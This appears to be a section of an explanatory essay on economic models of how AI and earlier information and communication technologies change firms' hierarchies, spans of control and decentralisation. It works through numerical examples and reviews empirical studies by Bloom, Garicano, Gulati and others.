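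Before AI, the firm with the most people also produced the most output. With AI at 0.85, the firm with the most people has 14.3 and produces 12.7 units, while a one-person firm produces the most output, at 13.3 units.

The claim that advanced AI makes firms "more decentralized" also needs care, because the paper bases it on the span of control. In the largest firm, the only person is at the top, and the 13.3 AI agents below solve 85% of their problems without help. Problem-solving has therefore moved to the bottom of that firm, but not to other people.

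One can instead count only the problems that people solve without help while doing the task themselves. Before AI, workers solved 29 million of the 76 million problems they met, or 38%. With basic AI, people who do tasks, including those who work alone, solve 14 million of 53 million, or 27%. With advanced AI, they solve 36 million of 85 million, or 42%. The share still moves in the direction the paper claims, although the changes are modest.

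Workers solve a larger share of problems on average because 8.6 million people who used to answer other people's questions now do routine work. Nobody in the model learns anything, so no individual solves a larger share than before. The rise is therefore less encouraging than the word "decentralised" might suggest. From the point of view of those 8.6 million people, their firm has taken away a specialist role, while 34.5 million less knowledgeable workers now take their questions to a machine instead of a person.

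The model leaves open who has authority in the 14.3 million firms where AI is the solver. Workers could be free to ignore the AI's answers or required to follow them. Output in the model would be the same either way, because the AI's answers are never wrong and workers have no reason to reject them. In a real claims office, it would matter a great deal whether a clerk could pay a claim that the software had marked for refusal.

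The 30 million people who direct basic AI might be independent business owners, which would make ownership far more dispersed than before, or they might be employees of a few large companies. In either case they rent their AI agents, so the asset that does most of the work belongs to whoever owns the compute.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Fixed costs, which the model leaves out, could give people who direct AI a reason to combine into larger companies. Someone with knowledge 0.75 who directs basic AI earns 3.48 × (0.75 − 0.425) = 1.13 units. If connecting the AI to a firm's records cost 0.2 units per firm, she would lose nearly a fifth of her income. If ten such people formed one company, they could share one system and pay 0.02 each. Together they would produce 26 units, about three times as much as the largest firm before AI.

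The paper justifies leaving out such costs by arguing that adapting an existing AI model costs far less than developing a new one. It cites a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of about 100 very large companies, 94% of which were building on existing models. The survey supports the idea that few firms need to develop their own AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a small firm can adapt a model as cheaply, per employee, as a large one.

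The assumption that everyone has equal access to a single AI is easier to defend. Compute can run any AI, so its owners will run whichever earns most, and the paper shows that only the best AI stays in use if all AIs need similar amounts of compute. A weaker one can stay in use if it needs much less. But if one company had exclusive use of an AI at 0.95 while everyone else used one at 0.85, its best people could each direct 40 agents instead of 13.3. With many such people, the company could gain a large share of the industry's output, and concentration would rise for a reason that the paper's model excludes.

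The limit of two layers affects firms with human workers more than those with AI workers. An extra layer of people above AI agents gains nothing in this model. Agents are plentiful, so there is no reason to reserve the best people for the hardest problems when they could answer easier ones for other agents. But an advanced AI could be useful in the middle of a hierarchy, where it would answer human workers' questions first and pass on only the 15% of problems it can't solve. The person at the top could then support 13.3 workers who knew nothing, compared with 2 in the two-layer model. Firms that employ many people might therefore survive advanced AI more easily than the example suggests. The paper reports that its conclusions about who gains carry over to any number of layers, but it doesn't report the same for firm size.

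Abundant compute is a strong assumption. In the basic example, people direct 104 million agents, more than one per person, and the assumption requires that some agents be left over. With less compute than that, its price would rise above what an agent produces alone, and fewer people would find it profitable to direct AI. With no compute, the economy would be the same as before AI.

Tasks could also run out before compute does. In the paper's appendix, which covers this case, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve. If the AI's knowledge level is 0.85, 85 million of the 100 million people would be out of work. Firms would still have hierarchies, but with people only at the top, so employment per firm would be almost useless as a measure of how much firms produced.

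Prices are some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the main model, an AI agent costs as much to rent as an equally knowledgeable person earns, because there is always more work for both. The December 2024 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that an hour of a technical graduate's work on a fairly complex task corresponds to about 191,000 tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers charge for AI, and at OpenAI's prices in late 2024, that many cost less than two dollars, far below a graduate's hourly pay. Part of the gap arises because AI completed only about 30% of the tasks that people in the same evaluation did. But if AI that could fully replace the graduate stayed that cheap, it would be hard to keep assuming that there is always more valuable work to do.

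Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, can review documents and analyse contracts by itself but can't argue a case in court. The paper places such systems between AI that only gives advice and fully autonomous AI, which can do everything a person can. One-person firms at the top of the size distribution exist only towards the autonomous end of this range, because they need AI that can finish a task by itself.

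## What happens when AI only advises or coordinates

Non-autonomous AI only gives advice, so a person still has to do every piece of work. One example in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* is a customer-support assistant that suggests replies while an employee talks to the customer. Some systems only advise because they aren't good enough to work alone, and others because a regulation requires a person to act.

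In the paper's model, limiting AI to advising or coordinating reverses several of the results for autonomous AI. People move from problem solving into routine work whether the AI is basic or advanced. The largest firms grow in both output and number of employees, and one-person firms with very large output never appear. The smallest firms produce less with basic AI and more with advanced AI.

### Why advice moves people into routine work

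Firms get advice for free when AI can only advise, because compute is still abundant and the part not used for advice sits idle. They would have to pay for autonomous AI, which costs what it could earn working alone. With free advice, a worker whose AI adviser has a knowledge level of 0.425 earns all of the 0.425 units she produces on average. The least knowledgeable worker earned 0.36 before AI, so nobody would use an AI adviser with a knowledge level below 0.36.

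Take the same economy of 100 million people, with h at one half. Workers below some knowledge level c ask AI for help, workers between c and d ask human solvers, and everyone above d is a solver. The help that people give must again equal the help that workers need from them:

1 − d = ½ × [(d − d²/2) − (c − c²/2)]

Nobody can gain by switching, either. If A is the AI's knowledge and p is the pay of the least knowledgeable solver, a worker at c must earn the same with a human solver as with AI, and a person at d must earn the same as a worker or a solver:

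d − ½(1 − c)p = A

1 − ½(1 − d)(p + d − c) = p

Each left-hand side is the worker's output minus her share of her solver's pay. The paper proves which way the smallest and largest firms change, and these equations show by how much.

| | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who ask a person (millions) | 76.4 | 70.6 | 25.0 |
| Workers who ask AI (millions) | – | 10.1 | 73.3 |
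| Human solvers (millions) | 23.6 | 19.3 | 1.8 |
| Smallest firm's output | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Median firm's output | 2.43 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Average firm's output | 2.93 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Largest firm's output | 8.47 | 10.4 | 112 |

Basic autonomous AI draws people into problem solving because it makes routine work cheap. AI that only advises increases the supply of help without adding workers who need it, so human solvers become less valuable and human workers more valuable. The 4.3 million least knowledgeable solvers become workers if the advisory AI is basic, and the 21.8 million least knowledgeable do if it is advanced.

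The largest firms grow because these former solvers are excellent workers. With basic AI, the best worker can solve 80.7% of problems instead of 76.4%, so a solver who knows everything can support 10.4 people instead of 8.5. Autonomous AI at the same level shrinks the largest firms because the best solvers direct agents that can solve only 42.5% of problems.

In the smallest firms, two workers who know nothing used to rely on a human solver who could handle 76.4% of their problems. With a basic AI adviser instead, they produce 0.85 units between them, down from 1.53. They still choose the AI because the human solver took more than half of what they produced, so their pay rises even though the firm shrinks. With an advanced AI, which knows more than the solver it replaces, both pay and output rise.

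The lower end of this size distribution is somewhat arbitrary. If advice is free, two workers who share an AI adviser could just as well each form a firm with an adviser of their own. The paper assumes that firms use all of an adviser's time, which they would have reason to do if compute cost even a little.

The figure of 112 is fragile for a different reason. The workers in that firm can solve 98.2% of problems, and the span formula is least reliable when workers need so little help. If supervising each of them also took 5% of the solver's time, she could support 17 instead of 112. The same 5% would cut the largest span before AI from 8.5 to 6, so the largest firm would probably still grow, but by far less.

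Limiting firms to two layers also affects who uses AI, because a worker can then ask for help only once. A worker whose knowledge is close to the AI's gains more by asking a person, so workers with knowledge between 0.101 and 0.425 ignore the basic AI even though it is free and has more knowledge than they do. If they could ask the AI first and a person afterwards, and asking took none of their own time, they would all use it.

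How much more decentralised problem-solving becomes depends on whether AI's advice counts as help. If it does, the share of problems that workers solve without help rises from 38% before AI to 40% with basic AI and 49% with advanced AI, only because people with more knowledge are now workers. If a worker and her AI adviser count as one, the share rises to 45% with basic AI and 85% with advanced AI. In a claims office, clerks advised by advanced AI would seldom need a supervisor's help.

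### When people have to check the AI's work

So far, the AI has either answered correctly or flagged that it couldn't answer. Real systems also give wrong answers that look right. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this problem to a model of a firm with workers and solvers. The solvers know everything, while the firm chooses how much its workers know and pays higher wages to those who know more.

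One way to use AI in this firm is to have it do the easiest tasks while workers check the results and do the rest. The span of control then depends on four new quantities. (The paper's symbols differ.)

- The automated share, a, is the proportion of tasks that AI does.
- The error rate, e, is the chance that AI gets one of those tasks wrong.
- Checking time, v, is the time a worker needs to check an AI result, as a fraction of the time it takes to do a task by hand.
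- Rework time, r, is the time a worker needs to redo a task that AI got wrong, measured the same way.

For each task the firm takes on, workers spend 1 − a + a(v + er) units of time. They still refer the share of problems they can't solve, 1 − x, to a solver, where x is their knowledge. The span, counting only people, is therefore

[1 − a + a(v + er)] / (h(1 − x))

Without AI, this is the same as the earlier span formula. With AI, a firm that needs fewer workers can afford more knowledgeable ones. In the model, if automation cuts workers' time by a fifth, the firm wants workers who know a quarter more. They must also know at least as much as the AI, or they couldn't check its work.

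The next table shows a firm with 1,000 tasks under way. It uses one of the paper's sets of illustrative values (h = 0.5, v = 0.4 and r = 0.8) and assumes an error rate of 25%.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Workers' knowledge | Solvers | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.41 | 297 | 3.37 |
| 50% | 800 | 0.51 | 246 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 680 | 0.80 | 100 | 6.80 |
| 90% | 640 | 0.90 | 50 | 12.80 |

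Automating half the tasks removes 20% of the workers but only 17% of the solvers, so the span narrows slightly. Beyond that point, the firm must hire much more knowledgeable workers to check harder work. These workers rarely need help, so the number of solvers drops quickly.

Xu and colleagues present this initial fall as common to every use of AI they study, but under their formulas it happens only if workers solved fewer than half of problems before AI. Suppose automation cuts workers' time by 1%, so that the firm hires workers who know 1% more. If workers used to solve 40% of problems, the share that reaches solvers falls from 60% to 59.6%, a drop of only 0.7%, so the firm loses workers faster than solvers. If they used to solve 80%, the share falls from 20% to 19.2%, a drop of 4%, and the span widens from the start. The clerks in the claims office solved at least half of problems, so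 the initial fall would not happen there.

For AI that advises workers, the condition is the opposite. Advice lets workers attempt problems beyond their own knowledge, but they can't judge whether the AI's answers are right, so a solver has to check them. The firm uses the AI only if checking and correcting its answers takes less of the solver's time than answering the questions directly. It then hires less knowledgeable workers, who bring solvers more work. As the AI improves, the span falls at first only if workers could solve more than half of problems before AI. For example, with h at 0.8, v at 0.3 and an error rate of 10%, workers could solve 65% of problems before AI, and the span falls from 3.57 to 3.25 and then rises to 3.81.

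The same firm therefore can't have an initial fall with both uses of AI. In these examples, the fall would also be too small to detect easily in real data. The two uses differ more in whom the firm hires. Automating tasks leads it to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, while advice lets it hire people who know less.

AI can also answer workers' questions before they reach a solver, as the consulting firm McKinsey's internal system, Lilli, does for junior employees. If solvers have to check the resulting work, and a firm adopts such a system as soon as it becomes worthwhile, the firm's span drops immediately because it hires less knowledgeable workers, then widens as the AI improves.

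The model holds the number of tasks fixed, so it can predict how many people a firm needs for those tasks but not the firm's output or sales. With 80% of tasks automated, the firm in the table needs 780 people instead of 1,297. If reliable automation made it worthwhile to hire only workers who could solve everything, the firm would no longer need separate solvers and would have one layer.

These results depend on the firm checking every AI output and catching every error. That is most plausible in work such as software, law and financial analysis, where people can often tell whether an answer is wrong and mistakes are expensive. The authors expect weaker effects in creative work, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

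### When AI saves managers' time

Managers also spend time on routine coordination, such as briefing people. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that reduces this work but leaves some decisions to a person. In a newsroom, for instance, AI could write up minor news items, while an editor would still decide whether to publish a disputed story.

In the model, each subordinate takes up a share c of a manager's time:

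c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + K)

Here c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI adjusted for how well it saves coordination time, and f is the part that AI can't remove. The span of control is 1/c. As AI improves, c falls towards f, so the span rises towards a limit of 1/f.

Farach sets c₀ at 0.3, so each subordinate takes 12 hours of a manager's 40-hour week and a manager can supervise 3.3 people. If f is 0.05, or two hours a week, this span rises to 5.7 when K is 1, 13.8 when K is 10 and 19.1 when K is 100, but it can never pass 20. If f were zero, the span would be 337 when K is 100 and would keep growing as K rose.

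The cap also means that a firm still needs managers. A firm with N workers and a span of S needs about N/(S − 1) managers, including those who supervise other managers. The next table applies this formula to a firm with 8,000 workers.

| | Span of control | Managers | Levels of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.3 | 3,429 | 8 |
| Limit if f is 0.1 | 10 | 889 | 4 |
| Limit if f is 0.05 | 20 | 421 | 3 |
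| Limit if f is 0.025 | 40 | 205 | 3 |

With f at 0.05, the number of managers falls by at most 88%. Halving f roughly halves the number who remain. These figures assume the workforce stays at 8,000. If easier coordination let the firm expand to about 65,000 workers, it would need as many managers as before.

Farach points out that a firm can keep growing despite a limit on the span of control if it can hire or promote more managers. The remaining human decisions then add to the firm's costs but don't limit its size. A firm that can't add managers will eventually run out of people to supervise new work.

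The manager can supervise more people because each takes less of her time, as when the claims supervisor answered questions faster. She still makes the important decisions, so the wider span doesn't decentralise problem-solving or authority.

The cap exists only if the number of remaining decisions grows with the team. If an editor had to make ten difficult decisions a week however many reporters she had, AI could keep widening her span by making each reporter easier to coordinate. Fixed duties that took half a manager's time would halve the number of people she could supervise, but AI could still raise that number without limit.

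It is also unclear whether AI will leave these decisions to people. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which AI models had to choose between ways to continue software and research projects. Their average accuracy was 62.3% when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. This gives some reason to think such decisions are hard to automate. The difficulty may not be permanent, though, because advice drawn from earlier attempts at the same tasks raised an AI system's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The benchmark didn't measure how much time managers spend on these decisions, and Farach chose the values of f without estimating them from firms.

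### Comparing the three models

| | *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (advice only) | Xu and colleagues | Farach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Answers workers' questions | Does tasks or gives advice, and people check it | Reduces managers' routine coordination |
| Span of control | Widens for everyone who remains a solver | May narrow at first, then widens | Widens, but never beyond 1/f |
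| Layers | Limited to two | Two, or one if workers can solve everything | Fall |
| Firm size | Largest firms grow by output and employees; smallest shrink with basic AI and grow with advanced AI | Output is fixed; automating tasks reduces employees | Workforce is fixed; the number of managers falls |
| Main assumption | AI's answers are right, and advice is free | The firm checks every AI output and catches every error | Each subordinate needs some attention that AI can't replace |

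The most robust prediction is that sufficiently good AI lets each manager supervise more people. This holds in all three models because AI reduces the help or supervision that a worker needs from other people. AI is less certain to reduce the number of management layers. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, it does so only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, including the cost of mistakes. A firm that needs its middle managers to catch expensive errors could keep them even if the AI were cheap.

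The finding that no one-person giants emerge is also fairly robust as long as people have to do every task, because a firm then needs more people to do more work. But the model assumes that advice doesn't make anyone faster. If an AI adviser let a lawyer draft twice as many contracts in a day, her firm could double its output without hiring. An AI that saves that much time is in effect doing part of the task.

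The size of these changes depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. In Farach's model, the cap is 10 subordinates if each needs four hours of a manager's week, and 40 if each needs one. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the direction and size of the first change depend on how much workers could solve before AI, and checking time largely determines how many workers the firm still needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open question, and predicts that it will vary with the goal and the field.

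A firm could measure some of this by recording how long managers spend on consequential decisions about each subordinate's work, before and after it automates routine coordination. If that time stayed the same, Farach's cap would become much more credible. If it kept falling, managers' spans could grow well beyond the caps in these examples.

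## How cheaper information and cheaper communication change who decides

Economists have decades of evidence on how earlier software changed who makes decisions and how many people each manager supervises. Computers make it easier both to look things up and to ask somebody else, and the evidence looks contradictory unless one separates these two effects.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two jobs. A century ago, ambassadors had to make even very serious decisions alone, because it was so hard to communicate with the government at home. Cheaper communication now lets ministers give instructions at any time, so ambassadors decide little. Nurses have gained responsibility over the same period, because cheaper information lets them diagnose and treat many complaints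 that used to need a doctor.

### Looking things up and asking for help

Bloom and colleagues use a version of the knowledge hierarchy in which the firm chooses how much its workers learn. Every problem has to be solved, and managers can solve any of them. For each kind of problem, the firm can either pay for workers to learn the answer or pay a manager to give it whenever the problem comes up. As in Garicano's original model, workers learn the common problems and ask about the rare ones. The dividing line shifts when either learning or asking becomes cheaper.

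In the claims office, each clerk settles 20 of 25 daily claims alone and asks the supervisor about the other five, which takes twelve minutes each, or an hour a day. Suppose that each extra week of training cuts a clerk's remaining questions by the same percentage, and so cuts the time the supervisor spends on that clerk by the same percentage too. The firm stops training when the time saved is no longer worth the cost of another week. If the firm has trained its clerks by the right amount, it stopped when each clerk took up an hour of the supervisor's day.

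Suppose a messaging system cuts the time needed to answer each question to six minutes. Answering the questions of a clerk with the old training would then take only half an hour a day, so the last weeks of that training would no longer pay for themselves. The firm shortens training until each new clerk's questions again take an hour a day to answer. New clerks then ask ten questions a day and settle only 60% of claims alone.

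If a searchable database instead halves the cost of training, more training pays for itself, and the firm keeps training clerks until each one's questions take up only half an hour a day. At twelve minutes a question, that is 2.5 questions, so clerks settle 90% of claims alone.

| | Minutes per question | Questions per clerk per day | Share clerks settle alone | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
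| At the start | 12 | 5 | 80% | 8 |
| Asking takes half the time, training unchanged | 6 | 5 | 80% | 16 |
| Asking takes half the time, training adjusted | 6 | 10 | 60% | 8 |
| Learning costs half as much | 12 | 2.5 | 90% | 16 |
| Both costs halve | 6 | 5 | 80% | 16 |

The findings of a study of the office therefore depend on when it is done. Soon after the messaging system arrives, the supervisor oversees twice as many clerks, and they work as independently as before, as the basic span formula implies. Once less-trained clerks have replaced the old ones, the supervisor is back to overseeing eight and handles a larger share of the problems.

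The span returns to exactly eight only because each week of training removes the same percentage of questions. If the early weeks removed a larger percentage than the later ones, cheaper communication would leave the span above eight, and if they removed a smaller percentage, below eight. Bloom and colleagues therefore don't predict how communication technology affects spans. They predict that communication technology reduces the share of problems workers solve, and that cheaper information raises both that share and the span.

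### Planning software, design software and intranets

To test these predictions, Bloom and colleagues combined two surveys of manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers from the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers and asked who made various decisions. The marketing company Harte-Hanks had recorded which software and equipment firms used. About 950 firms appeared in both surveys. Most were medium-sized, and half had fewer than about 350 employees.

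The researchers measured the authority of both plant managers and workers. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without head office's approval, and how much say the manager had over hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing new products, and sales and marketing, then combined the answers into one score. For workers, they asked who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. They counted workers as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true in 7.6% of firms. They also asked how many people reported directly to the plant manager, typically six or seven.

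They then chose three technologies that each mainly lower one kind of cost:

- Enterprise resource planning software brings a company's data on orders, stocks, production and staff into one system. If a fire closes a supplier of filters, a plant manager can see how many filters are left, which orders are at risk and who else sells them. This makes information cheaper for managers.
- Computer-aided design and manufacturing software lets production workers design a part and program the machines that make it, with less help from engineers and managers. This makes information cheaper for workers.
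- Intranets link a company's sites, which makes communication cheaper. The researchers identified them by the private data lines that firms leased.

The results below compare firms that had each technology with similar firms in the same country and industry that did not.

| | Plant manager's authority | Chance that workers are autonomous | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | 0.19 standard deviations higher | – | – |
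| Design software | – | 10 percentage points higher | 28% wider |
| Intranet | 0.19 standard deviations lower | 4 points lower, but possibly by chance | No clear difference |

(Dashes mark combinations outside the main tests.)

Every clear result goes in the direction the theory predicts. The number of computers per employee, which earlier researchers often used to measure technology, had no reliable relationship with plant managers' authority. The theory would predict this, because a computer makes it easier both to find things out and to ask head office. But the same result would appear if computers didn't matter, so the support for the theory comes from the opposite results for planning software and intranets.

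The effects are small. In the early 2000s, US firms had about 60% more computing capital per hour worked than EU firms. Bloom and colleagues calculate that a 60% increase in the use of planning software would raise plant managers' average authority by 0.038 standard deviations. They call this substantial because it matches the effect of raising the share of employees with degrees by 38%, but that comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because education had only a modest link with authority in the same data.

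Planning software may also affect the size of firms, measured by the number of plants. If plant managers need less help, head office can oversee more of them. Firms with planning software were more likely to have several plants, but the software may not be the cause, since firms with many plants also have more reason to buy software that combines their data.

The theory is about who knows how to solve a problem, whereas the survey measured who had the authority to decide. These are the same people only if firms let whoever knows the answer make the decision.

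### Whether the technology caused the difference

The opposite results for planning software and intranets weaken the kind of explanation in which firms that already trusted their plant managers were more willing to buy them planning software. Firms with planning software were also more likely to have intranets, so if some firms simply liked both technology and delegation, intranets would have been associated with decentralisation too.

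The opposite results also count against some rival theories. If both technologies mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, both should have reduced the need for head office. If both mainly helped head office learn what was happening in the plants, both should have moved authority up. If design software had mainly automated workers' tasks, workers would have had fewer decisions to make.

Bloom and colleagues used differences in the price of telecommunications to get better evidence of causation. Leased lines cost much more in some countries than others, largely because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. Countries such as Poland, where lines were expensive, and Sweden, where they were cheap, also differ in many other ways, so the researchers compared industries within each country. Some industries rely heavily on intranets wherever they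 are, so expensive lines should affect them most. In countries with high prices, firms in those industries were less likely to have intranets, and their plant managers had more authority.

To test the effect of planning software, the study used firms' distance from Walldorf, the small German town where SAP, the market leader, is based. Firms farther away were less likely to have SAP's software, and their plant managers had less authority. Distance did not predict whether firms used other companies' planning software, which makes it less likely that firms near Walldorf were just keener on all such software.

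These tests support the direction of the effects but provide very little evidence about their size. They imply that planning software raises plant managers' authority by 1.9 standard deviations and that intranets lower it by 2.8, about ten and fifteen times the simple estimates, respectively. An intranet can hardly change a manager's job that much. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring the technology made the simple estimates too low, but the tests are also statistically weak. The F-statistic measures how well distance or price predicts who has the technology, and economists prefer it to be at least 10. The reported figures imply about 5 for distance and 3 for prices. The distance test also covers only 161 firms.

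The evidence on workers is weaker than the evidence on plant managers. Design software was so rare that the result for it comes from the equivalent of about 18 firms out of 614, and the researchers had no comparable test of causation for this software. The negative effect of intranets on workers' autonomy is clearer in some alternative versions of the analysis, but never very strong. The interviewers spoke to plant managers, so the data on workers' autonomy are the managers' opinions of it.

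Planning software may also make information easier to get for senior managers, not only for the people below them. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms, IT managers agreed much more strongly that the software gave managers better information than that it sped up communication. But they thought it informed top managers about as well as middle managers. Head office could use that information to take decisions back, though whether it does so depends on more than how easily it can learn what it needs to know.

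### Computers, teams and unfamiliar technology

In an influential earlier study, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) found that firms with more computers also tended to have more decentralised work. They combined a mid-1990s survey of about 300 large American firms with records of the computers those firms had owned since 1987. The survey questions covered self-managing teams and how much say workers had over their own work. Bloom and colleagues later reused the questions on workers' authority.

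Firms with more computing tended to have more teamwork, more authority for workers and more educated staff. The link between computing and higher output was strongest in firms that also had the other features. The researchers concluded that these features and computing were complements, meaning that each was worth more in combination with the others. To make good use of better information from a machine, workers need both the ability to interpret it and the authority to act on it.

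This study treats computing as a single thing, so it can't show whether cheaper information or cheaper communication mattered more. Its positive result for workers suggests that cheaper information had the larger effect on the shop floor in the 1990s. But firms may have introduced teams first and bought computers for them afterwards. The finding that computers pay off most alongside delegation gives firms a reason to adopt both, but it doesn't show that buying computers will decentralise a firm.

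In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and three co-authors explain why owners might delegate less as information spreads. In their model, an owner has to decide how to use a new technology. A manager knows more about whether a given choice will work but may also pursue personal aims. If many similar firms have already tried the technology, the owner can learn enough from them to decide without the manager. Otherwise, it is better for the owner to delegate, despite the risk that the manager will put personal aims first.

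The theory predicts more delegation in firms close to the technological frontier, in industries where firms differ a lot from one another, and in young firms, because firms in all three groups have less to learn from others' experience. The researchers found these patterns in three sets of data on French and British firms in the 1990s. One measure of delegation in the French data was whether a firm had profit centres, whose managers are responsible for their own units' costs and revenue.

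These patterns are correlations and may have other explanations. Young firms, for instance, may attract managers who want independence. Even so, the theory qualifies the idea that cheaper information decentralises decisions. In Bloom and colleagues' model, information helps subordinates who would otherwise have to ask a superior, while in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it helps superiors who would otherwise have to trust a subordinate. A technology that informs both could leave the division of authority unchanged.

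### Flatter corporations with stronger head offices

Large American companies became flatter at the top while computers were spreading through them. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 of these companies from 1986 to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven. The number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter.

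*Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012) found that most of the managers added to these companies' top teams were functional managers, who run one activity such as finance or human resources for the whole company, rather than general managers, who run a division. Companies that invested more in information technology tended to add more administrative functional managers. When a company-wide head of finance joins the top team, she may well take over decisions that each division used to make for itself. Many people had assumed that these companies were instead pushing decisions down, since a chief executive with seven direct reports has less time for each.

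Wulf concluded in 2012 that flattening had often brought more control from the top, the opposite of what its advocates promised. Klein (2013) argued in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* that the data show no general trend towards smaller and flatter firms. The evidence on flattening at the top is fairly strong, but it doesn't cover the levels below division heads, where most employees work, and a company could lose a level near the top while gaining one in its factories.

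Technology was probably not the main reason for the flattening. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) attributed much of it to competition from foreign trade. They also found that greater investment in communication technology went with more levels of management, while information technology in general had no clear effect. The knowledge hierarchy model predicts more levels when questions become easier to pass up, because the firm can then make more use of specialists. But this is a rough test, because they could measure technology only for broad industries, not individual companies.

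In the knowledge hierarchy, if the helping cost is fixed, a wide span means that workers need little help. At the top of these companies, a wide span seems instead to have meant that the chief executive had recruited more people to help run the divisions. A chief executive's span of control is therefore a particularly bad measure of decentralisation, whether of problem-solving or of authority.

### Software that helps colleagues coordinate

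Intranets appear to have centralised authority, but workers sometimes communicate with colleagues rather than a manager. Collaboration software lets a team see who is doing what, divide up tasks and comment on each other's work. In the claims office, a clerk could use it to see that a colleague handled a similar flood claim last week, and ask him instead of the supervisor.

Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, distinguish tools that help managers supervise from tools that help people work without supervision. Software that tracks what employees do on their computers lets one manager watch more of them. Collaboration software reduces the number of problems that reach a manager. Either kind of tool can reduce the number of managers a firm needs, but only the second kind reliably decentralises decisions.

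Cheaper information and cheaper communication are easy to confuse because a manager can supervise twice as many workers if either the time each request takes or the share of problems workers refer is halved. Counting managers therefore can't distinguish the effect of software that monitors clerks from that of software that lets them help one another.

Gulati and colleagues therefore looked at both the number of managers and signs of decentralisation. They followed 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019, using online career profiles to count the people in senior positions and about 27 million job advertisements to see what skills the companies wanted. They counted a company as a user of collaboration software once one of its advertisements listed Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen as a required skill. By 2019, 41% of the companies counted as users, up from 4% in 2010.

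The main comparison covers 622 companies that adopted the software and 941 that did not, matched on size, age, profitability and number of business lines. After adoption, managers' share of employees fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the other companies, from an average of about 25%. That is a fall of 3.2%, or about 81 fewer managers in a company of 10,000 people. Advertisements for non-managerial jobs used 5% more words about making decisions independently and mentioned 7% more skills for working with colleagues.

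In estimates that do not adjust for company size, the number of managers grew about 4% more in companies that adopted the software than in those that did not, and the number of other employees grew about 20% more. The adopters therefore gained employees and had fewer managers per employee, rather than simply dismissing managers. However, growing companies may be more likely to buy such software, so the difference in growth is poor evidence that the software made them larger.

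Several checks strengthen the main result. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, and the result holds after adjustments for cloud computing and new project management methods. Companies that adopted the charting program Tableau showed no similar change. The effect on managers' share was larger in services than in manufacturing, where physical machinery probably limits how far workers can reorganise their own tasks.

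The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The main measure leaves out first-line supervisors, whose work collaboration software seems most likely to replace. When Gulati and colleagues included the level that contains them, the fall grew to 1.7 points. When they took the total number of employees from career profiles instead of company accounts, the fall shrank to 0.2 points. Another test, based on whether similar companies had already adopted the software, gave a fall of 6.2 points, which is implausibly large for a project-management tool.

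The evidence of decentralisation is also indirect. A job advertisement for someone who can "work independently" shows what the company wants, or what it thinks applicants want to hear, but not who makes decisions such as approving a payment. Gulati and colleagues checked their measures against employee reviews and government surveys of occupations, which makes the measures more credible as signs of how people work. However, they still capture problem-solving and cooperation better than authority.

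These results don't fit well with the idea that easier communication always centralises decisions. Bloom and colleagues considered whether easier contact between coworkers would reduce the need for head office, but rejected this as an explanation for the effect of intranets. Both findings can be right, because a private line to headquarters makes it easier to ask the boss, while a shared task list makes it easier to ask everyone else. The simple knowledge hierarchy leaves out the second possibility because workers in it can ask only someone above them.

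### Why AI could move decisions either way

AI reduces the effort of both finding information and asking for help, often within the same product. An assistant that tells a clerk what a policy covers makes information easier to find. It makes asking easier if it also condenses a long claim file into a paragraph, so that the supervisor can answer in three minutes instead of twelve. The effect on who solves the problem depends on which kind of effort falls further.

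In the claims office, suppose AI halves the cost of learning but cuts the time per question by three quarters. Clerks then settle 60% of claims alone, down from 80%, and the supervisor can support sixteen clerks. If AI instead cuts the cost of learning by three quarters and halves the time per question, clerks settle 90% alone and the supervisor can support thirty-two. The supervisor can support more clerks than before in both cases, but clerks settle a larger share of claims themselves only in the second.

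AI also blurs the distinction between information and communication. A clerk who asks an AI system about a claim is both looking something up, as in a database, and handing over a problem, as she would to a supervisor. If the answers are good, she will take fewer questions to her supervisor, so her problem-solving looks more independent. She also has less reason to learn the answers herself. Someone who studied her work could therefore find her more autonomous but less knowledgeable than earlier clerks, a combination that can't occur in the older model.

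Gulati and colleagues think AI could resemble either kind of tool they describe. If it mainly helps managers supervise, there may be fewer managers, each with more power, and workers may gain no autonomy. If it mainly helps people work without supervision, its effects should resemble those of collaboration software. They add that AI could make work harder to supervise, at least at first, and firms would then need more managers per employee.

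## How turning local knowledge into data moves decisions to headquarters

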